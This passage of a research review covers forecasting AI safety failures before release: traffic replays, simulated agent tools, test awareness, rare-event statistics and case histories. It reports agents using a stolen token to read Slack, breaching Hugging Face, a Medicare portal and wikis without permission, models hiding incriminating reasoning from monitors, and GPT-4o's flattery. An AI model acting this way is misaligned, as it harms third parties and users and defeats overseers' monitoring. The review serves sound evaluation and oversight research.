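An operator can look for this kind of error before release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. The simulation estimated GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000, while its live rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives about 54, which is closer to the observed 63.4. But the adjustment doesn't always help. For non-violent crime, it would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, when the observed rate was 11.4. OpenAI published this kind of check with the GPT-5.5 forecasts in April 2026, and warned that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes had significant biases.

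Comparing simulated rates for both models also helps explain why the predicted directions were more reliable than the predicted rates. If the simulation underestimates a failure by the same factor for both models, it still predicts the direction of the change correctly.

### Do models recognise a replay?

A replay uses messages from real users, so it should be harder for a model to recognise as a test than most probes. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

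Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for conventional tests, including coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to provoke scheming. The model's reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

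A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while working. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during each task. That reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% of the scheming tests. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt such remarks, and that the replays contained fewer such surprises than live traffic. If so, the lower rate in simulated conversations would be another sign that the simulated environment was imperfect.

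These results do not show that replays beat every other test in this respect. Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, and Williams and colleagues did not include them in this comparison. OpenAI says many of its existing tests use production data and avoid the problem.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their next reply may involve hundreds of tool calls, many of which read or change something outside the conversation. The operator usually can't restore every outside system to its state at the time of the conversation, and letting the new model act on the live systems could do harm, as it could in a shadow release.

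Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tested the idea on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and supplied the simulator with four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical command can get an identical response, including any temporary breakdown
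- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of past commands and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services, so that it can look things up without changing them

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, the judge, the real ending of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, but they had also strengthened the judge's instructions.

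A simulation that a judge mistakes for real use can still give the wrong failure rates, so the rates need a separate check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with the same model, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model doing one company's programming work.

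A later use of the method was less reassuring about realism. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be due to the models rather than the simulation. Still, the close match for GPT-5.2 in chat evidently doesn't carry over automatically to newer models working with simulated tools.

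The replay produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one flagged case, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read the user's Slack messages without asking. Among tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

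Some of this improvement could come from how the monitor detects misbehaviour. It judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the flags will overstate the improvement.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether public conversations could replace them. They used WildChat, a collection of 1 million conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to publication in return for free access to the models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The failure rates in these replies differed from those in live use by a factor of 2.44 on average,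 compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates in the replayed conversations and in live use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But errors in the predicted rates were about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure linked to agents' work as for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of those six, so the good match for GPT-5.1 may have been partly luck. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so they offer few chances to see a long task go wrong.

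Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning, which some definitions of failure depend on. A grader that sees only a model's statement can't easily tell whether the model believes it to be false. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Researchers can use public conversations to put the same questions to models from rival companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models made by four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, the ranking based on these flags nearly matched the Petri ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's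 o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 could share the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a stronger check.

The same concern applies to the main study. OpenAI's staff chose the failures, OpenAI's models graded them, and outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private. Registering the forecasts in advance makes it harder to choose favourable results, but it can't show whether the graders are lenient.

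### What a replay leaves out

The main study of ChatGPT traffic excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and conversations with attached files. If only attached files trigger a fault, its forecast rate would be zero, and the fault would also be missing from the check after release, which excludes the same conversations.

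A replay also stops after one reply, and the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model. This could hide a failure that builds gradually, such as a model encouraging a lonely user to depend on it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in early experiments. The 2.5-fold limit on errors from outdated openings is also somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4's own openings contained its earlier replies. But the same test can't detect failures that appear only after the sampled part of a conversation, or only in traffic the study excluded.

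New uses are a more serious gap. If a model gains the ability to book travel, last month's conversations will contain few such requests. People's requests also change without a new feature. The rate of the typical kind of failure varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled conversation openings from a long period for breadth, but later concluded that the most recent weeks might have been better.

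Sample size sets another limit. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of failure needs more than one example, and Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, they calculated that the audit could rule out only new kinds that occur at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 or higher. In the running example, a new failure could therefore occur up to 28 times a day and the audit might not find it.

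The assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, so a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would reach a user about once every ten days. Replaying a full day's traffic would have about a 10% chance of producing the failure at least once. Sampling riskier openings more often and weighting the results would improve those odds, but only if some past openings can trigger the failure.

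## How can failures too rare for the logs be produced and counted?

An operator can make a model fail more often than usual, study the failures, and then calculate how often they would occur without the interference. This is the main option for failures that have never appeared in a log, because weighted sampling can only find cases already in the log and replays of past conversations can't measure very rare failures.

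The alternative is plain sampling: running the unaltered system repeatedly and counting the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the relative standard error after N runs (the standard error as a share of the rate) is about 1/√(Np). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, that means about 100 million runs. This equals about 100 days of traffic in the running example, where users would still meet the failure about once a day.

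Operators may want realistic examples of a failure, perhaps to fix it or to train a monitor, or they may want to know how often it occurs. A method may do only one of these. A language model can write an imaginary example of a failure, but this doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A statistical forecast can estimate that rate without producing any examples.

### Sampling from an altered model

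Importance sampling of outputs uses the same correction as weighted sampling of a log. The operator builds an altered version of the model that fails more often, collects k replies from it, and estimates the original model's failure rate as

estimated rate = (1/k) · Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is a failure and 0 if it is sound. The weight p/q compares the probability that the original model would write exactly that reply, p, with the probability that the altered model would, q. Software can calculate both numbers by multiplying the token probabilities along the reply.

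Suppose the original model fails once in a million replies, and the alteration makes every failing reply 100,000 times as likely, so the altered model fails once in ten replies. Among 1,000 altered replies, staff should find about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.00001. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million, with a relative standard error of about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million replies to match that precision.

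Real alterations raise the rates of different failures by different factors. Suppose half of the original model's failures are invented refund deadlines and half are leaked account details. The altered model invents a deadline in one reply out of ten but leaks details in one out of 100,000. An invented deadline then has a weight of 0.000005, while a leak has a weight of 0.05, which is 10,000 times as large.

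In about 99 experiments out of 100, the 1,000 replies contain no leak, and the estimate is close to one in two million, half the true rate. In the remaining experiment, a single leak raises the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. The method is unbiased because the estimates average to the true rate, but hardly any single experiment gives the right answer. The low estimates also look trustworthy, since each is based on about 100 equally weighted failures and has a calculated standard error of about 10%.

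A rule that Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, take from the statistical literature gives the number of replies needed as roughly

e^D / q(S), where D = average over real failures of ln(p_S(x)/q_S(x)).

Here q(S) is the altered model's failure rate, p_S is the probability of reply x among the original model's failures, and q_S is its probability among the altered model's failures. If both models fail in the same ways, D is zero and a few dozen failures are enough. If D is 10 and the altered model fails in a tenth of its replies, the operator needs about 220,000 replies. With fewer, the estimate will probably be too low.

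*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of importance sampling on 313 requests for harmful content. The researchers adjusted the internal activations of five open models to make them comply more often, and used software to choose the strength of the adjustment. A stronger adjustment produces more failures but makes the replies less like what the original model would write. To limit this mismatch, the researchers could blend the two models' probabilities for each token, or let the original model finish a reply that the altered one had begun.

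Plain sampling had already shown that testing each request once can be misleading. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Results from importance sampling with 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with those from the 10,000 plain samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling. In a separate test with harmless but leading questions, the savings were larger for sycophancy than for made-up facts, which were more common.

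This evidence is thinnest for the rarest failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, a plain sample of 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no failures out of the comparison. They also report estimates as low as five in a trillion, which are too low to confirm by plain sampling. The method saved a lot of work at rates the researchers could check, but accepting its estimates at one in a million still mostly requires trusting the weights.

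Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. One rewording of the request with the five-in-a-trillion estimate raised the probability to 1.5 in 1,000. An operator who wants a rate for live traffic therefore has to average over the requests users send. The operator also needs access to the model's weights to make the alteration, which rules out most companies that rent a model from a provider.

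Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique from statistical physics that needs no access to weights. They sample from a biased distribution,

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(−λφ(x)),

where φ measures some property of the text and λ controls how strongly the sampling favours extreme values of it. The software starts with one reply, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that produces the biased distribution in the long run. Afterwards the software combines the results for several values of λ and removes the bias by weighting.

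Dorman and colleagues used this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. They compared it with 4.2 million plain completions of a single story opening, using about the same number of generated tokens for each approach. The biased runs reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than those in the plain sample, which contained few or none of the hardest texts. However, doubling the length of the runs changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly 100%, so those are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

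### Reaching a failure in stages

Splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. Simulated driving is the easiest example to picture, and developers there faced the problem of rare failures before language models were widely used. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) cites a 2018 study of autonomous driving among the work it builds on.

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian on one trip in a million, and the simulator records the narrowest gap between them on every trip. The developer runs 1,000 random trips and keeps the 100 with the narrowest gaps. Software then makes small changes to these trips, such as shifting when the pedestrian steps into the road. It keeps a changed trip only if its gap is no wider than the widest among those 100, and it rejects some changes that would be unlikely in normal traffic. Once this has produced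 1,000 close calls, the developer keeps the closest 100 and repeats the process until the trips end in collisions.

If s is the severity score and L₁ to L₆ are increasingly severe levels, the last of which is the failure itself, then

Pr(failure) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L₆ | s ≥ L₅).

If a failure requires passing through six stages, each with a probability of 0.1 given the previous one, its overall probability is one in a million. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, each stage's estimated probability has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Relative variances approximately add when the estimates are multiplied, so the total is 0.054, which corresponds to a relative standard error of about 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, while plain sampling would need 1/(0.000001 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million, for the same precision.

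Those are ideal conditions. The runs in each later stage are variations on 100 survivors, so they resemble one another and carry less information than 1,000 independent runs. If each stage were only as informative as 250 independent runs, the standard error would double to about 46%.

Splitting can also miss an entire cause of failure, as importance sampling missed the leaks. If some collisions come from a sensor fault that occurs on trips with wide gaps, the early stages will discard nearly all of those trips, and the final estimate will usually leave out that kind of collision.

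Language models rarely have a measure of how close a run is to failure, like the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Xun and colleagues point out that most unwanted behaviour is all-or-nothing. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't. An operator could ask a grader to rate how close each run came to failing, but splitting would then depend on whether higher-rated runs really are closer to failure.

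*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by choosing two failures with natural scores: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that consisted almost entirely of repetition. Both waste a lot of computing power. The researchers needed only the models' replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models.

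The test prompts were strings of 40 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary of a small language model, so the researchers could define the prompt distribution exactly and make small changes to it. The table shows some results for overlong replies, all with the same source of prompts. The last column is the number of failures expected in the same number of plain runs if the estimate is right.

| Model | Length counted as a failure | Estimated rate | Runs | Failures expected from plain runs |
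|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20,000 tokens | 0.39% | 2,800 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 | 25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20,000 tokens | 100% | 200 | 200 |

Splitting clearly helped with Claude. Under ideal conditions, the estimate in the first row has a relative standard error of about 17%, and plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 runs to match it. The gain for GPT-5.4 was small because 25 failures already give a usable estimate. The paper reports results from "as few as 200 evaluations", but those come from 16 of the 40 cases with open models. In those 16, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, and no splitting took place.

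Eshra and colleagues checked splitting against plain sampling in four of their settings, running splitting five times in each. In all four settings, the average splitting estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They don't claim that the estimates are accurate at much lower failure rates, where they had nothing to compare them with.

The failure rate depended heavily on the prompts. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong replies 54.5% of the time when the prompts were generated from its own vocabulary, and 0.93% of the time when they were generated from another small model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often the failures occur in deployment. To estimate the rate for its own users, an operator would have to replace the random strings with a realistic model of what those users send, and the estimate would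 only be as good as that model.

The lowest rates that anyone has checked directly come from much smaller models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often random inputs make models with one, two or four layers choose a particular token. Earlier researchers had run each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight types, so rates could be measured down to about one in a billion. The rarest tokens appeared only about four times, so their true rates are rather uncertain.

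Importance sampling over input texts often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their rate as zero. An older method that works on the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the activations. Their estimates centred more closely on the true rates but were more scattered, and some were far too low because their statistical description of the activations missed extreme values.

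When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the older method on two of the three model sizes and about as well on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the older method did better because it usually overestimated. An operator deciding whether a dangerous failure is rare enough for a model to be released may well prefer the second kind of scoring, but an estimate of zero is a poor basis for release under either.

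### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast failures among many future queries from a much smaller test, even if no failures occur in that test. They first estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that each produced an acceptable reply in testing may have very different elicitation probabilities, and most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

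The forecast then takes three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
3. To forecast the highest score among n queries, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ_n)).

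The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of S falls in a straight line.

Suppose an operator tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of eliciting the failure, and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A tenfold increase in the query's rarity has cut the number of zeros by a third, from six to four. If this pattern continues, each further tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining zeros. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time.

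The researchers tested two groups of behaviour. In the first, a language model wrote large numbers of queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and the forecasts were for Claude models from 2024. In the second, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of instructions. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

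For the dangerous substances, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average error in the probability was below 0.02, so the worst misses were presumably on tiny probabilities. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

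Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, as a stand-in for the real behaviour. That probability is quick to calculate, but it doesn't count other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. For the multiple-choice questions, forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

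An operator may care more about the chance that anyone sees the failure than about the single riskiest query. If each of n queries receives one reply, that chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i elicits the failure. For 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 probability, the chance is 63%.

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption would fail if attackers learned which requests work, or if a new feature brought new kinds of request. The line is also fitted to only ten queries, so one unusual query can change its slope. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. They suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has tested that.

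Measuring elicitation probabilities by plain sampling also takes many replies. With 100 replies per query, most queries with a probability of one in 1,000 will produce no failures. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling for this step. They also used their own estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the new set was only about 2.3 times as large as the old one.

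### Do generated failures resemble real ones?

To find out whether generated failures are realistic, researchers need a large collection of real ones to compare them with. Xun and colleagues built one from a billion labelled replies by Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, with 50 million replies to each of 20 user prompts. They kept the replies short and chose behaviours that simple text-matching rules can detect, such as swearing, mentioning goblins or repeating a word three times. The benchmark has 21 tasks, and the behaviours range in frequency from one in 100,000 replies to one in ten.

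Each method had to build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its replies. Xun and colleagues then measured each sampler's coverage, which is how well it reproduces the full range of real cases, and its realism, which is how plausible its cases would be for the original model. Coverage is essentially the D in the importance sampling formula, with a cap on how much any one reply can contribute.

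The low-compute methods, which gave the model special instructions or adjusted its activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model, while their samples were still far from the real cases. The simplest training method collects real cases by plain sampling and trains the model to imitate them. It overtook the low-compute methods only after about a million runs. Five more elaborate training methods from earlier papers learn from the sampler's own output, which should in principle make real cases unnecessary. When given more compute, none of them did better than simple imitation with the same compute, except one that scored higher on realism alone, by less than one standard error.

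The responses to one prompt, which asked for the meaning of "get sandbagged", show what a poor score means. In the real cases of swearing, the model explained the phrase and happened to use an obscene word. The imitation sampler produced similar explanations. A sampler based on special instructions swore at the user, and one based on adjusted activations produced strings of broken words with an obscenity among them. The text-matching rule counts all of these as the behaviour, but a developer who saw only the broken words would misunderstand how the model fails.

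Angell and colleagues also adjusted activations and got much better results, possibly because of the type of behaviour they studied. In the benchmark, adjusting activations reached the 10% threshold every time on 12 tasks and never on the other nine, and success depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity. Angell and colleagues studied compliance with harmful requests, which earlier research had already shown how to influence by adjusting activations. The method may not work as well for other failures, such as inventing a refund deadline.

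The benchmark's samplers also gave poor estimates of how common a behaviour was. When the researchers estimated this from 960 replies per sampler, the best of the low-compute methods were off by an average factor of about 20 to 90. The imitation method was off by a factor of about four at its largest setting, roughly 4 million runs. Plain sampling with 4 million runs would find about 40 cases of even a one-in-100,000 behaviour, for a standard error of about 16%. At these rates, plain sampling is the better choice for an operator who only wants to know the frequency. A trained sampler makes more sense as a source of examples, or if the operator can reuse it for many prompts.

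The tasks were deliberately easy. Every method did worse when Xun and colleagues moved to full-length replies and two behaviours that only an AI grader could recognise, even though both behaviours were more common than one in 5,000. Training took too much compute to test on larger models, where the methods that need little compute again produced samples far from the real cases.

Training a monitor on unrealistic failures can make it miss real ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 generated failures contain broken words, but only 20 of every 1,000 real failures do. A monitor that learned to flag only broken words would catch 90% of the generated failures but 2% of the real ones. In the earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, training a grader on some kinds of constructed misbehaviour made it miss more of another kind, which suggests that such problems can occur in practice. Failures prompted by random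 strings of tokens carry a similar risk, because the monitor may learn to recognise the strange prompt and ignore the reply.

An operator who knows the weights p/q can use them when training the monitor, so that replies the original model could plausibly have written count for more. This helps only if the weights are fairly even, since otherwise the monitor learns from just a few examples.

Generated failures can suggest a simple check that an operator can then test on real traffic. Dorman and colleagues noticed that the story model's texts that were hardest to read were often extremely repetitive, with one syllable continuing for dozens of tokens. Their measure of reading difficulty requires several complete sentences, but software can count repeated tokens while the model is still writing, so they propose the count as an early warning that takes little compute. They did not measure how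 many acceptable stories it would stop.

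## How have failures in live AI systems been discovered?

People have usually noticed serious failures before automated monitors detected them. In the best-documented cases, the monitors either missed the failure or raised an alert that staff judged unimportant. The operator often already had records that would have revealed the failure. Detection took between three days and more than two years.

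### GPT-4o and the flattering update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

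OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. The model scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test scores and A/B results and launched the update.

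The user ratings in the A/B test were weaker evidence than they appeared, because training for this update had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them in a test, even if it does so through flattery.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so there was no measurement to weigh against the good ratings. Measuring it would not have taken many labels, because the behaviour was evidently common. If, for example, 5% of the old version's replies and 8% of the new version's were sycophantic, labelling 2,000 replies from each would have shown a difference of nearly four standard errors. Staff or an AI grader could have labelled replies that the A/B test had already generated.

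After the launch, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good, and give hands-on testing more weight.

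### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software and servers that run its Claude models, which overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic took about a month to find one of them, which affected few conversations at first.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Worse replies from Claude Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
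| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| A code change exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely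 to go there too.

Users noticed the problems first. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for the company to investigate. Anthropic had publicly confirmed two of the bugs by 9 September, when the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote about its notice. On 12 September, it reported in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that staff had identified the causes.

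Anthropic's own tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer may miss them. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Even if misrouted requests had failed 10 percentage points more often than others, the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.08 points in early August and 1.6 points in the worst hour.

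The complaints were also confusing because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, and Anthropic serves Claude on three types of hardware and through other companies' platforms. On Amazon's service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. Privacy controls further slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

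Much of the evidence was probably in Anthropic's records from the start. The company later calculated what share of requests had gone to the wrong servers, so it must have had some record of the routing. A simple rule could have counted Thai characters in replies to English questions without an engineer reading any of them. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters before it deploys new code. It also promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on its production systems.

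### OpenAI's agents on other people's systems

The most serious cases of 2026 involved agents that OpenAI was training or evaluating internally. These agents were not available to customers, but they acted on live websites and servers belonging to others.

The best-known attack was on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team noticed around the end of May that agents were going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security monitor flagged suspicious activity. The on-call staff traced it to agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

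The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert its researchers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The monitor had worked on 27 June, so a more sensitive one might not have helped. Staff needed a clearer rule about which alerts should stop an evaluation.

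OpenAI then searched its records for similar behaviour and found a case that had gone unnoticed. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending had opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

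- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September:** Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the security weakness and took the portal offline.
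- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learned of the incident.

The government announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

The Australian government's systems had not detected the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

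OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the access. It took up to 55 of those days to find the incident and at least 29 more to send the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations immediately. The company is also adding monitoring during training and reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

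Records of the Medicare access existed from the day it happened, but reading runs at random would almost certainly not have found them. If 100 of a billion runs contained such an intrusion, staff who read 2,000 random runs a day would find one about every 14 years. OpenAI found the incident because, after the Hugging Face attack, it had a reason to search and knew what to look for.

Outsiders discovered some of the other activity. Independent researchers traced agents' edits on public wikis back to 11 May 2026, according to Willison's summary of their timeline. A later Fortune (2026) article says OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Researchers at Transluce, an AI security firm, said an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website, according to Hindustan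 Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The department found no evidence that its site was affected.

### The Epic sepsis model

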